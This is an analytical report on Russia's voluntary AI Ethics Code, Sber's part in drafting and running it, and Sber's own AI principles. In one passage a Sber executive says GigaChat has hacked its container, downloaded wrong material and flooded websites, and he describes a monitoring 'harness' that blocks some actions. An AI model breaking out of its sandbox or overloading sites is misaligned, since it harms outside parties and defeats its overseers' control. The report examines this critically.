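# Sber, Russia's 2021 AI Ethics Code and Sber's own AI ethics principles

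## What the Code is, who wrote it and what it asks

Russia's national Code of Ethics in the Field of AI (the Code) is a voluntary set of principles for the people and organisations that build, sell, use or regulate artificial intelligence in Russia. Sber helped write the Code and was among the first organisations to sign it, on 26 October 2021. Sber is the group around Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and it develops the GigaChat language models. Earlier in 2021 it had adopted five AI ethics principles of its own, which are mandatory for the whole group according to EWDN's *Sber adopts artificial intelligence ethics principles*.

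The state controls Sber. The Finance Ministry holds 50% of Sberbank's capital plus one voting share, according to AKM's *The Savings Bank intends to allocate 850.2 billion rubles*, and half of the bank's dividends go to the treasury. Accounts of the Code often describe it as joint work by business and government, but Sber belongs partly to both.

### Why Russia chose a code

The Code is soft law, meaning written rules of conduct that no court or regulator enforces. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory*, classify codes of conduct and declarations as soft law. They find that most countries, including Russia, have chosen soft law for AI because it is flexible and avoids excessive administrative barriers.

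In October 2019 the President of the Russian Federation approved a national AI strategy running to 2030 through *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). Paragraph 48 calls for adapted legal rules and for ethical standards, but warns that excessive regulation could significantly slow the development and introduction of AI. The regulatory tasks listed include developing ethical rules for human interaction with AI, easing access to data and simplifying testing. The strategy also provides for an association of businesses and scientific organisations to coordinate its implementation and help the government draw up the action plan.

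Ten months later the Government of the Russian Federation set out the approach in more detail in *Концепция развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта и робототехники* (2020), a framework for regulating AI and robotics until 2024. It acknowledged that Russia had no special legislation on either. It made stimulating the technology the basis of regulation and reserved restrictive rules for cases where AI carried an objectively high risk of harm. The use of AI alone was not to be a ground for restriction. The government wanted more self-regulation, including through codes of ethical rules, and wanted developers closely involved in preparing legislation. It also saw public distrust as one of the main obstacles to wider use of AI. A code that the developers drafted themselves suited this approach much better than a general AI law would have. According to www1.ru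 (2025), the digital ministry and the industry association that drafted the Code have since prepared a draft successor to the framework for the period to 2030.

That association is the AI Alliance. Herman Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, announced it in November 2019 at AI Journey, Sber's annual AI conference. TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO* lists six founders: Sberbank, the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group (now VK), the mobile operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund. Gref described it as a public-private partnership, with the Ministry of Economic Development in charge on the government's side. According to the AI Alliance (2026), Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chairman, chaired the Alliance's supervisory board in July 2026.

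The political request for a code also came at Sber's conference. In November 2019 President Vladimir Putin suggested there that companies and professionals consider drawing up moral rules for dealings between humans and AI (TASS, *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*), and he returned to the idea there on 4 December 2020. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), by the American research organisation CNA, summarises the second speech. The same issue reports that Sberbank drafted the first version of the state's "Artificial Intelligence" federal project, a spending programme for 2021 to 2024, and that Sberbank's AI competence centre developed the final version, worth 36.3 billion rubles. The programme included public discussion of AI ethics, and the Code was to become part of it.

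### Drafting and signing

The AI Alliance wrote the Code in 2021 with the Analytical Center for the Government and the Ministry of Economic Development. The Presidential Administration supported the work, and experts from HSE University in Moscow took part. The draft was then discussed at the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament), the Civic Chamber (a state consultative body) and Digital Economy (a non-profit organisation).

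The breadth of the consultation is hard to judge. According to HSE University, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said about 500 experts took part in developing the Code. *AI Ethics Code*, the AI Alliance's slide presentation, reports that "more than 1,000 experts" discussed the text. The two figures may count different things, and neither source describes what the experts changed.

Several participants expected the Code to lead to legislation. At the Federation Council round table in September 2021, Senator Irina Rukavishnikova argued that the principles should develop into legal norms (AI Alliance, *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council*, 2021). Ruslan Ibragimov of HSE University, who had worked on the draft, predicted that its provisions would become part of technical standards and legislation.

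Sber's part in the Code is documented only in outline. Andrey Neznamov, managing director of Sber's centre for AI regulation, headed the Alliance's working group on regulation, the group closest to the subject, while the draft was under discussion. He also presented the draft's principles to the Civic Chamber, where he called for openness about AI's risks and about its "successes and failures in application", according to the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Civic Chamber*. The heading of the corresponding principle in the signed Code mentions the level of development, capabilities and risks, but not failures. At the signing, Vedyakhin said that Sberbank "had considerably contributed" to the Code, according to the AI Alliance's statement. These accounts don't tie Sber to any particular clause.

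The ceremony took place at the Moscow offices of the state news agency TASS, during a forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust". Chernyshenko and Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff of the Presidential Administration, attended. TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* lists the six Alliance members as signatories, along with the Skolkovo innovation centre, the telecoms company Rostelecom, the nuclear corporation Rosatom, the security firm InfoWatch and the property platform Cian. HSE University's longer list adds universities and research bodies, including ITMO, MGIMO and the Kurchatov Institute.

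### Scope and principles

The authoritative text is the Russian one, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*. It covers the creation, introduction and use of AI at every stage of a system's life. It applies only to civil systems, not military ones, and only to ethical questions that Russian legislation and technical regulation do not already settle. Its scope therefore narrows as new laws on AI settle more of these questions.

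Within those limits, the Code is addressed to a very wide group. An "AI Actor" is anyone, including foreigners, who takes part in the life cycle of an AI system in Russia or in relation to people there. The term covers developers, data suppliers, manufacturers, operators and customers, as well as the officials and experts who write rules for AI.

The conduct rules stand under six principles:

1. The main priority in developing AI is to protect the interests and rights of people, collectively and individually.
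2. Those who create and use AI need to be aware of their responsibility.
3. A human always answers for the consequences of using AI.
4. AI should serve its intended purpose, in places where it benefits people.
5. The interests of developing AI stand above the interests of competition.
6. Information about AI's level of development, capabilities and risks should be as open and truthful as possible.

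The fifth principle is milder than it sounds. It covers fair comparisons between systems, professional competence, and cooperation among developers, such as warning one another about critical vulnerabilities. It also covers national repositories of models and attracting Russian private investment, which are more industrial policy than ethics.

### "Must", "recommended" and "may"

The six principles contain 23 clauses, and the Russian verbs show how firmly the drafters meant each one. Thirteen clauses mainly use *должны* ("must"), and eight use *рекомендуется* ("it is recommended"). The clause on human oversight uses *следует* ("should"), and the clause on certification uses *могут* ("may"). Some clauses mix two verbs.

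The "must" clauses include some basic duties. AI Actors must know and obey Russian law (clause 1.3). They must not allow the use of AI to harm life, health, property or the environment, and they must not even design or test a system capable of deliberately causing such harm (2.4). They must not hand responsible moral choice to a machine, and a human must always answer for what the system does (3.2). The Code defines "human" here as a natural or legal person, so a company can be responsible instead of an individual.

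The Code only recommends risk assessment. Clause 1.5 encourages AI Actors to assess a system's possible effects on society and human rights, and to watch for those risks over the long term. For critical applications, "in special cases", the drafters welcome an assessment by a neutral third party or an official body, provided it does not damage the system's operation and security or expose the developer's trade secrets. Ibragimov told HSE University that the Code prescribes an independent assessment of risks, but the signed text does not require one. Telling people that they are dealing with AI is also only a recommendation, as is every clause under the fifth and sixth principles, including those under the heading about maximum transparency.

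Under the permissive clauses, organisations may set up voluntary certification and labelling for AI systems (2.8), create internal ethics commissions, and publish collections of good and bad practice, all of which they could do without the Code.

Even where the Code says "must", it is usually making a recommendation. An organisation that joins agrees voluntarily to follow the Code's "recommendations", a word that covers all 23 clauses. The exceptions are duties that exist without the Code. Clause 2.6, for instance, tells AI Actors to comply with the law on personal data, which binds them whether or not they have signed the Code.

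The Code's English versions lose much of this grading. The AI Alliance's October 2021 version, *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, uses "should" for three different Russian verbs. The Alliance's later edition, *AI Ethics Code*, is closer to the original on the recommendations but still softens most of the "musts".

| Clause | Russian text | English, 2021 | Later English edition |
|---|---|---|---|
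| 1.4 Check for intentional discrimination | must | should | should |
| 1.5 Monitor risks over the long term | recommended | should | encouraged |
| 2.4 Do not use AI to cause harm | must not | should not | should not |
| 2.5 Disclose the use of AI | recommended | encouraged | encouraged |
| 3.1 Provide human oversight | should | should | should |
| 3.2 A human answers for consequences | must | must | must |
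| 5.1 Compare systems fairly | recommended | should | encouraged |

The later edition also seems to be written with foreign signatories in mind. It replaces the legislation of the Russian Federation with "national legislation", drops the references to Russian strategies, and turns the "national school" of AI development into an international one.

### Four clauses up close

Clause 1.4, on discrimination, requires AI Actors to take measures to verify that the data and algorithms they use to sort people do not lead to *intentional* discrimination. It also encourages them to build tools that detect and prevent discrimination by race, nationality, sex, political views, religion, age, social and economic status or details of private life. Under an exception in brackets, rules that an AI Actor has openly declared for different groups of users do not count as discrimination, even where those characteristics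 define the groups.

The "must" covers only intentional discrimination. To show why AI ethics is needed, the AI Alliance's presentation gives the example of a recruiting tool that favoured men because of patterns in past hiring data. That can happen without anyone intending it, so the case is left to the recommendation. The exception for declared rules has innocent uses, such as a children's version of a service or a cheaper tariff for pensioners. But a lender could also announce that its scoring system applies stricter rules to borrowers over 60, and the announcement alone would take the practice out of the clause, even though age is on the clause's list. The drafters added no test of whether the difference is justified, so only the duty to obey existing law would still constrain the lender.

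When an interaction with an AI system affects human rights and critical areas of life, clause 2.5 recommends that AI Actors tell users in good faith that they are dealing with AI and let them end the interaction if they wish. In 2020 the Russian government had listed disclosure as an unresolved question and thought rules might be needed where there was a real risk to people's rights. The Code keeps that condition but does not list the critical areas, so a developer has to decide whether, say, a university course is one. The Alliance's presentation also gives the example of an AI system that taught at a university for six months without the students noticing. The Commission for the Code's implementation has since confirmed the narrow reading. It says on the Code's website, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, that disclosure is desirable but should not be a universal requirement.

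Clause 2.9 is headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AI systems". Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system improves its own design, and each version is then better at producing the next. The phrase does not appear again after the heading. The clause itself is about "strong" AI, which the strategy approved by Russia's President in 2019 describes as able, like a person, to solve varied problems, think, interact and adapt. The clause encourages AI Actors to cooperate in identifying and verifying information about ways of creating such systems, and in preventing the threats they may pose. The 2021 English version omits "information about", which makes this read more like a duty to inspect methods than a duty to share knowledge.

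The second sentence of 2.9 is firmer, stating that the use of strong AI must be under state control. It does not extend that control to research or training, and the 2019 strategy makes creating strong AI an aim of basic research. It also names no state body, threshold or procedure. A voluntary code could hardly give the state new powers, so the sentence is best read as the signatories' statement that they would accept such control.

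Clause 3.1 calls for comprehensive human oversight of any AI system, to an extent that depends on the system's purpose. Examples include recording significant human decisions during the system's life or keeping logs of its operation. AI Actors should also make the use of AI transparent, and allow a person to cancel or prevent the system's socially and legally significant decisions, "where reasonably applicable". If a bank refuses loans automatically, for instance, an employee should be able to reverse a refusal. But the clause leaves the bank to judge what is reasonable, so the bank could argue that reviewing millions of small decisions is not. The qualifier drew criticism within a year, in TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*.

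### Joining the Code

The second section of the Code covers its implementation. An organisation that wants to join applies to the Commission, which admits it and enters it in a public register. The AI Alliance, the industry association that drafted the rules, also administers them by running the Commission's secretariat.

Each signatory appoints an ethics officer, who is responsible for applying the Code and acts as the contact person on AI ethics. The Russian text uses the present tense, "appoint", which normally expresses a duty in Russian legal drafting. The next sentences weaken this duty by only recommending that signatories name the officer on joining, if possible, or within two months. Signatories may also create internal ethics commissions, though the 2021 English version mistakenly gives this power to the officers. The Code also recommends developing guidelines and checklists, without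 specifying who should do so.

The text has no procedure for complaints, no penalty and no provision for removing a signatory who ignores it. It does offer an incentive in clause 2.1 of the second section, which says that joining and following the Code "may be taken into account" when an AI Actor receives support measures, or in its other dealings with AI Actors. Since the Code counts rule-makers as AI Actors, those dealings can include dealings with officials. The clause does not specify which support it means or how much weight membership carries. CNA put the federal project's grants for small AI businesses at 7.08 billion rubles, so a small developer might reasonably conclude that signing was worth the trouble, though the clause guarantees nothing. The AI Alliance's own list of reasons for businesses to join focuses on reputation, customers' confidence and a way to make their position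 known to the state.

The number of signatories grew slowly at first. Chernyshenko had suggested that up to 100 companies might join by the end of 2021, according to CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021). The Code's website gave a total of about 30 after that year's AI Journey conference. The AI Alliance has since counted 1,294 signatories, and its public register, *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ*, lists Sber first.

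## Sber's own principles and the bodies that apply them

Sberbank's executive board approved the group's five AI principles at the start of March 2021, almost eight months before Sber signed the national Code.

An earlier version of the list dates from 2020, when Vedyakhin told a World Economic Forum summit that AI algorithms must be controllable, interpretable, stable, honest and unbiased. He also named five risks, according to Mondo Visione's *Sberbank Takes Part In WEF's 4th Summit* (2020): loss of control, untraceable algorithms, unreliable decisions, manipulation of public opinion and discrimination. Four of his principles reappear in the 2021 list, but "responsible" replaced "honest". The 2021 list does not mention manipulation of public opinion, the risk that honesty was presumably meant to address. That omission matters more now that Sber has GigaChat, launched in 2023, which generates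 text and images for millions of users.

### What the five principles promise

PlusWorld's *Sber developed AI ethics principles* (2021) gives the full text of the principles in English. Some of Sber's promises are specific enough for an outsider to check in theory, while others are aims or general assurances.

| Principle | Could be checked, at least in theory | Aim or general assurance |
|---|---|---|
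| Secure AI | Sber does not let AI systems get out of control or harm people | AI is as safe and controllable as possible and must enjoy the trust of clients, employees and society |
| Explainable AI | Sber never uses AI to process citizens' personal data or corporate clients' information illegally | Sber takes responsibility for its use of AI and strives for maximum transparency, internal control and predictability |
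| Reliable AI | AI systems work stably, and Sber supports only lawful uses | Sber gives the highest guarantees of human rights and creates favourable conditions for developing reliable AI |
| Responsible AI | Nothing specific | Sber focuses on the needs of clients and employees, uses AI to improve customer experience and treats concerns responsibly |
| Fair AI | Sber uses AI on equal terms for everyone | Sber uses AI objectively and wants it to benefit human development |

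The promise about personal data is the easiest to check. A single finding by a court or regulator that Sber had processed someone's data illegally would prove a breach. But the law already forbids illegal processing, so customers gain little from the promise. The same is true of the promise to support only lawful uses of AI.

Where the principles go further than the law, they are much harder to test. Sber only "strives" for transparency, so it could run an opaque system without breaking the principle, as long as it was trying to be transparent. The second principle is called "Explainable AI", but it doesn't entitle anyone to an explanation, including customers who are refused a loan. Gref wrote in Sber's *Annual Report* for 2023 that AI made 100% of the bank's retail lending decisions.

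Sber's principles do not say how to measure the "equal terms" promised in the fairness principle, so no one can check the promise until Sber chooses a measure. In lending, "equal terms" could mean that two applicants with the same income and repayment history get the same answer, or that the bank approves men and women, or younger and older people, at similar rates. A scoring model can pass the first test and fail the second if the groups differ in average income.

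The first principle has had something closer to a practical test. In October 2026 Anton Frolov, the senior vice-president in charge of generative AI at Sberbank, dismissed American companies' stories of models escaping control as publicity. But he added that GigaChat does the same things, according to Vesti's *В Сбербанке уверены, что в США преувеличивают степень выхода ИИ за рамки задач* (2026), such as hacking the container (the closed environment in which the model runs), downloading the wrong material from the internet and flooding a website with requests. He considered all of this manageable and compared it to ordinary software bugs. He said Sber keeps its models in a "harness", which can include a second model that assesses the first one's actions and blocks some of them.

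Frolov's admission weakens his own argument, because if GigaChat also behaves this way, the behaviour is real, whatever American publicists say about it. Whether Sber has broken its first principle depends on what "out of control" means. Sber may well be keeping its promise if engineers only have to notice the behaviour and stop it, but it may not be if a model must never leave its container. Frolov did not say how many incidents there were or whether any of the websites belonged to outsiders.

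### How binding they are

Unlike the national Code, the five principles are mandatory, but only within the group. "We do not impose them on anyone beyond our group," Gref said, in PlusWorld's translation, adding that Sber did not consider them perfect. He also acknowledged that Sber had studied the best practice abroad and still had no answers to a number of ethical problems, and he promised to improve the principles as answers emerged.

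Vedyakhin was also interested in rules for others, and had already called in 2020 for common international principles and for monitoring to make sure everyone complied with them.

In March 2022, Sber's supervisory board approved a general staff code that gives the AI principles some force inside the bank. Its English version is titled *Code of Corporate Ethics and Business Conduct*. The Russian text, *Кодекс корпоративной этики и делового поведения* (2022), lists the five AI principles and describes them as binding on all the bank's employees. Staff who break the corporate code can face disciplinary measures if there are legal grounds, and managers consider compliance in appraisals and promotions, whereas signatories of the national Code face no comparable consequences.

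The effect of this threat is less certain. An employer can discipline someone for leaking client data, but it is hard to imagine how an employee could breach a promise that Sber treats concerns "responsibly". The corporate code has worked examples for bribery, insider dealing and money laundering, but none for AI. It is also somewhat unclear who is covered, because the 2021 announcement applied to the whole group, while the 2022 text refers to the bank's employees and lets group companies in other territories adapt the corporate code to local law and culture.

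Sber has no reporting channel specifically for AI. It runs separate lines for corruption and insider dealing, for fraud and leaks, and for cybersecurity. An employee worried about a biased scoring model would probably have to go to a manager or to the corporate ombudsman, who reports directly to Gref and accepts anonymous complaints. Outsiders can use the hotlines too, and staff must immediately report infringements of customers' rights, among other matters. So a customer harmed by an AI decision can complain, but the principles don't entitle them to a review or a remedy.

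### The working group on AI ethics

Sber set up a working group under its environmental, social and governance (ESG) committee to implement the principles. The group also settles disputed ethical questions about AI, helps to form an ethical culture among employees, and examines the risks of particular uses of AI. It monitors how well the principles are working and how society perceives them.

The most concrete of these tasks is the risk review, in which the working group and the Sber Group Risk Committee jointly assess the consequences of introducing an AI system. This should mean that people who deal with the bank's other risks also hear ethical objections. But a review starts "at the request of the internal customer", in PlusWorld's wording, or after "in-house requests", in EWDN's. An internal customer is a department that orders work from another part of the company. The department that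 wants a new scoring model may therefore decide whether to ask for an ethical review of it.

Relying on departments to ask for a review is a weak point in the design. They have least reason to ask when they are in a hurry or expect an unwelcome answer, and these may be the cases that most need a review. The published description does not give the working group a right to open a review itself, stop a launch or publish its findings. The Risk Committee and the bank's other controls may catch some of what the group misses, but how they divide the work is not public. The group also monitors the effectiveness of principles it is responsible for implementing, and the announcement mentions no outside members.

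### The Center for Human-Centered AI

Sberbank also has a Center for Human-Centered AI, whose staff are easier to identify than its duties. A contributors' page (Neznamov, 2025) lists Neznamov as the center's chief operating officer, Sofia Fokina as a manager and Irina Cheremnykh as an analyst. A caption from RIA Mediabank gives Neznamov's title as managing director. He and Fokina also hold posts in the Code's Commission.

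The Center's best-documented product is a book, *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (2024). Neznamov compiled it, Fokina and Cheremnykh edited it, and Alexander Krainov of Yandex was the scientific editor. It covers 42 ethical issues, including data privacy, autonomous systems, digital imitations of people and responsibility for the use of AI. The book is a guide to debates across the field rather than a review of Sber's own products.

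No public statement of the Center's mandate has been found, so it is unclear whether its staff review GigaChat or the lending models, whether they can object to a launch, and how they relate to the working group under the ESG committee. The Center's name fits Sber's business strategy through 2026, which aims to turn Sber into a "human-centric company". In his letter in the 2023 annual report, Gref describes this as helping people unlock their potential with a new generation of AI. This aim is mostly about better services and does not by itself imply any limit on what Sber builds.

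### What Sber reports about its AI

Sber publishes many figures on how much it uses AI and how much it earns from it. According to its 2023 annual report, AI had an economic effect of 350 billion rubles for the group that year and about 800 billion over three years, and GigaChat had reached 2.6 million users.

The report has an ESG part, and an independent practitioner verified its non-financial information under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checks other than financial audits. The practitioner aimed to confirm that the disclosures were accurate and that Sber complied with the United Nations' Principles for Responsible Banking. Such a check can show that a published number is correct, but it does not test whether a lending model treats applicants fairly or whether GigaChat stays in its container.

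Slides by Сбер (2025) describe how the bank prepares these reports. An ESG directorate works with the departments that hold the data, and subsidiaries submit figures through a common system. The figures go through internal controls before they reach the executive and supervisory boards. The slides highlight 16 indicators on matters such as energy, greenhouse gases, waste, staff turnover, training and sustainable loans. The reporting standards they list cover sustainability in general, and none is specific to AI. Sber could therefore use its existing process to collect and verify AI ethics data from the whole group if it defined indicators for them.

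Outsiders can confirm that Sber adopted its AI ethics principles and set up a body to apply them, but not that this body has ever changed a product. The 2022 corporate code says the bank continually updates its rules on ethical AI, which suggests that the 2021 text was not meant to be final, but there is no known revision of the five principles. There is also no known count of the cases the working group has reviewed, current description of the review bodies, or test or audit of GigaChat against the principles. Some of this may exist inside the bank or in the detail of its ESG reporting.

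### Sber's 2026 proposals for industry rules

In 2026 Sber's managers proposed common rules in three further areas, starting with software development. In June, at the St Petersburg economic forum, Sberbank's head of technology, Kirill Menshov, suggested a national competence centre for writing software with AI. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, called it "a very good idea" (В городе N, *Сбер предложил создать ИЦК по генеративной разработке программного обеспечения* (2026)). By August the proposal was for a council in which IT companies, scientists and customers would draw up common standards (RB.RU, *Сбер предложил создать Совет по ИИ-разработке* (2026)).

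The council began work in September with the ministry's support and Menshov as chairman. He argued that each company was deciding on its own which tasks to give an AI agent, how to check the results and when to keep a human involved. The council would therefore set principles of responsibility and requirements for quality and safety, according to Monavista's *Совет по генеративной разработке ПО определил ключевые направления работы* (2026).

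Managers from Alfa-Bank, the metals company UGMK and the AI developer red_mad_robot each lead a working group, but Sber chairs the council and leads two of the five original groups, as SIA's *Совет по генеративной разработке ПО определил ключевые цели и задачи до конца года* (2026) shows. The head of its software company SberTech leads the group on information security, which is to prepare the basis for later regulation. A Sber manager leads the group on tools, which is to work out common design patterns using Sber's harness as the example. If other companies adopt those patterns, Sber will have less to change than its competitors. Sberbank's representatives told CNews that by December the council had more than 70 experts from over 30 companies and had issued its first practical tools.

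In November a second council started work at APKIT, an association of more than 900 IT companies. Sber also proposed this council, and Menshov chairs both. According to ComNews's *Кирилл Меньшов возглавил Совет по ИИ в разработке и сопровождении ПО при АПКИТ* (2026), the new council will prepare proposals on improving regulation and on state support for the industry.

The same month, Kirill Tsarev, a first deputy chairman of Sberbank, called for common rules for AI agents in every sector. He told an insurance conference that companies should write the rules together with regulators and decide what rights and powers an agent may have (ABN 24, *Сбер: бизнесу и регуляторам предстоит разработать правила работы ИИ-агентов* (2026)). Businesses had already begun delegating to AI agents. In July, the Russian stand at an AI conference showed GigaNetwork, a platform on which different companies' agents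 negotiate directly with each other, according to the AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026).

The most detailed proposal came from Natalia Kharina, director of medical insurance at Sber's insurance company. She wants the whole industry to agree on a code for AI in medical insurance, although the Bank of Russia already has an advisory AI code for finance. *В «Сбере» предложили ввести кодекс ИИ для медстрахования* (Открытые системы, 2026) lists five principles. Insurers would protect medical data, define which tasks they may not leave to algorithms, and check algorithms regularly for errors and bias. Their use of AI must not lead to unjustified refusals or delays in care. Clients would be able to understand how AI affects a decision, who is responsible for it and how to appeal.

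The principles that Sber adopted for itself in 2021 include neither regular checks for bias nor a route of appeal. Kharina's list would be more useful to a patient whose insurer refused to pay for treatment than Sber's would be to a borrower, provided that the final code says who hears the appeal.

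## The Commission and Sber's place in it

The Code provides for a Commission, which the signatories' ethics officers created at a general meeting on 30 May 2022. According to the AI Alliance's *A Commission on AI Ethics has been established in Russia*, they elected ten people, with Sberbank's Andrey Neznamov as chairman. Of the other nine, five worked for universities and one each for Yandex, MTS, the Skolkovo Foundation and the Center for Strategic Research, a think tank.

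The officers also approve the Commission's rules, *Положение о Комиссии по реализации Кодекса этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2022). Any signatory's representative can stand for election, and the rules call for a balance between companies on one side and scientific and public organisations on the other. Members serve two-year terms and can be re-elected without limit. Neznamov won a second term in July 2024, according to the AI Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024). That term should have ended in July 2026, but a church statement still called him chairman that November, so he either won a third term or stayed on without a vote.

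### What the Commission may do

The Commission meets at least once a quarter and decides by simple majority in an open vote. The chairman approves the agenda and confirms each decision after the vote, but the rules do not cover what happens if he declines to confirm one.

The Commission admits signatories, sets up working groups, issues recommendations, and proposes changes to the Code and to legislation. It can also ask signatories for information, though their ethics officers do not have to hand over anything confidential. If an officer repeatedly ignores such requests without good reason, the secretariat may ask the signatory to appoint someone else.

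Federal and regional government bodies have signed the Code, according to the Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025), but under its rules the Commission does not consider how executive bodies, parliament, courts, regulators or the Bank of Russia apply it. If a ministry's algorithm wrongly refused someone a benefit, the Commission would not take up the case. Sberbank is within the Commission's remit because it is a commercial company, even though the state controls it.

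Members of the public can send the Commission a question or report an unethical use of AI through the Code's website. The AI Alliance promises a reply and publishes the most important answers. The 2022 rules set no procedure for these requests, so a person who reports a company has no right to an investigation.

### Can it punish a signatory?

The Commission's rules fill one gap in the Code by allowing a signatory to be removed from the register. The grounds include a breach of the Code and non-compliance that the Commission has confirmed. The Commission prepares a proposal for a Supervisory Board, which coordinates state bodies, businesses, experts and religious denominations. The rules do not give the signatory a right to reply or make clear who makes the final decision.

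Expulsion is the only penalty the rules name. They do not mention warnings or public rebukes, though the Commission could perhaps issue them under a general clause that allows "other functions" needed to implement the Code. The lack of a milder named penalty probably makes enforcement less likely, because an industry body would hesitate to expel a large bank over one biased scoring model.

There is no public record of the Commission rebuking a signatory or having one removed for a breach. An unannounced removal is possible, since the register lists only current signatories. The Commission can recommend leading organisations for recognition, and the Alliance's news page does report two AI ethics award ceremonies.

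### Where Sber's people sit

In April 2026 the AI Alliance listed 22 members of the Commission and an observer from the government's Analytical Center. Only Neznamov came from Sber, so Sber cannot outvote the other members. Six members worked at universities, and Elena Avakyan represented the bar. Others came from medical organisations, industry associations and companies including Yandex, MTS and the mobile operator VimpelCom.

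Sber's influence comes from the posts its people hold. Neznamov, who heads Sberbank's Center for Human-Centered AI, chairs the Commission. Sofia Fokina, also of the Center, is its executive secretary, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council*. The secretariat organises meetings and votes, takes the minutes, keeps the register and checks that decisions are carried out. It is also linked to Sber through Vedyakhin's post at the AI Alliance.

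Sber's staff also sit in five of the seven working groups, although they lead none of them.

| Working group | Where its leaders work | Members from the Sber group |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and humanitarian impact | MGIMO, ITMO University | Neznamov |
| Best practices | Yandex | Neznamov |
| Effectiveness of the Code's implementation | Center for Global IT Cooperation | Neznamov |
| Medicine | MeDiCase | Kirill Solntsev, Tatiana Smirnova |
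| Education | HSE University, ITMO University | None listed |
| Justice | Federal Chamber of Lawyers | Neznamov, Sergey Veresa, Artem Terpyachiy |
| Journalism and mass communications | Celsor | None listed |

Smirnova works for SberMedII, Sber's medical AI company, and Terpyachiy for its property platform Domclick. The public register lists both companies separately from Sber, so each should have its own ethics officer. That gives the group extra votes in Commission elections, but a few extra votes make little difference among more than a thousand signatories.

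### Recommendations and other documents

The Commission's recommendations are often more specific than the Code. In *Прозрачность алгоритмов искусственного интеллекта* (2023), on the transparency of algorithms, the Commission asks developers to explain in plain words what they trained an algorithm to do, describe the training data and its known gaps, and give approximate rates of false positives and false negatives. A bank that followed this advice would tell the public roughly how often its scoring model misjudges borrowers. Before launch, developers should state which uses of the algorithm they do not recommend.

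The Commission calls some conduct unethical, such as hiding poor results on public test data or deliberately making it hard for consumers to spot flaws in the training data. It also condemns contracts that penalise a customer for pulling out after a first stage of work reveals serious safety risks. An outsider could apply these standards to a real company. But the Commission describes all its transparency recommendations as optional, and developers may withhold trade secrets.

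Sber employs two of the twelve people who wrote the recommendations on digital simulations of people, *Этические рекомендации в области создания и использования цифровых имитаций* (April 2024). The recommendations cover living, dead and invented people. A simulation of a living person needs that person's explicit consent, given with an understanding of its purpose, audience and conditions. Public use of a dead person's likeness requires consent given during their lifetime, while family and friends make their own ethical choice about private use among themselves.

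There is an exception for historically and culturally significant people, if the simulation concerns activities of public and cultural importance. A film planned by Russia's Channel One with digital copies of five Soviet actors would probably have to rely on this exception, because actors who died before the technology existed could not have agreed to its use. It is debatable whether a new role counts as part of an actor's culturally important activity. The recommendations also ask developers to avoid uses that would have been unacceptable to the person or, after death, to direct relatives.

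The Commission considers it unethical to deliberately make users dependent on a simulated person, and it wants developers to warn users about the risk of attachment. Its members also discussed the psychological harm that simulations of the dead might cause, and voted to bring in psychologists before making recommendations on the issue.

Simulations should carry a constant, clear notice, such as a watermark, a readable caption or a spoken warning. The Commission's general answer on the AI Alliance's website is less strict. It does not call for disclosure in every case, because disclosure may sometimes be unjustified or the use of AI may already be obvious. The two positions are compatible, since a realistic copy of a person is more likely to mislead than a spelling checker. But they leave out many cases in between, such as a text-only customer service bot that writes like an employee.

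In September 2023 the Commission published a first version of its recommendation on the "trolley problem" for self-driving cars, the question of whom a vehicle should endanger when it cannot avoid harming someone. According to the AI Alliance's *The Trolley Problem* (2023), the recommendation addressed whether developers may build choices about harming people into an AI system at all, and what moral choices developers face. After a vote, the signatories sent it back for revision and more detailed study. By June 2025 the Global Digital Forum listed guidelines on autonomous transport among the completed documents.

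The same list includes guidelines on recommender systems and declarations on generative AI, responsible export and general-purpose robots. Since 2023 the Commission has also offered signatories model rules for an internal ethics committee to consider disputed questions.

Neznamov's White Paper on AI ethics is the broadest of these publications. More than 90 experts took part, according to the Global Digital Forum. It lists 32 contributors (Avakian, Byrdin and colleagues), including doctors, lawyers, philosophers and the deputy chairman of a city court. Five of them work at Sberbank's Center for Human-Centered AI.

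The Code also has a version for medicine and healthcare, which organisations signed at a ceremony on 25 April 2025. Sber and SberMedII each have a member in the medical working group, alongside doctors and rival developers of medical AI.

A partner article in the business newspaper Vedomosti, *Объединения и институты развития, формирующие правила игры* (2026), argues that the Commission's soft law responds to new technology faster than legislation does. The Commission did issue its advice on simulations while the technology was still spreading, but its guidance on self-driving cars had to go back for more work.

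### Checking whether signatories comply

One working group is meant to assess how well the Code is being carried out. Andrey Kuleshov of the Center for Global IT Cooperation leads it, and its members include Neznamov and representatives of Skolkovo, the software company Naumen and Bauman University. The group writes guidance for ethics officers, develops criteria for compliance and assesses signatories against them. The Commission must send the Supervisory Board an annual report on how signatories are implementing the Code.

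When the Commission was created, Neznamov said that Russia had developed "the tools to monitor compliance" as well as the Code. No compliance rate, annual report or assessment of a signatory appears to be public. According to the AI Alliance, he summed up two years' work at the July 2024 meeting by listing signing rounds, new participants, declarations, recommendations and the forthcoming White Paper. None of these shows whether a company had changed a product or failed an assessment.

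### Signatories in Russia and abroad

The number of signatories is the Commission's best-documented result. The AI Alliance's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* reported 113 by the AI Journey conference in late 2022. In July 2024 Neznamov counted more than 380 participants from 21 jurisdictions, and a news item from around the same time put the total above 400. The Global Digital Forum reported over 900 in 2025, and the Code's website showed 1,294 in April 2026.

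Much of this growth came later in 2024, when 423 organisations joined at a technology congress, roughly doubling the total. Applicants only have to send a signed declaration. The Commission can discuss a doubtful applicant further, but it seems unlikely to have looked closely at each of the 423.

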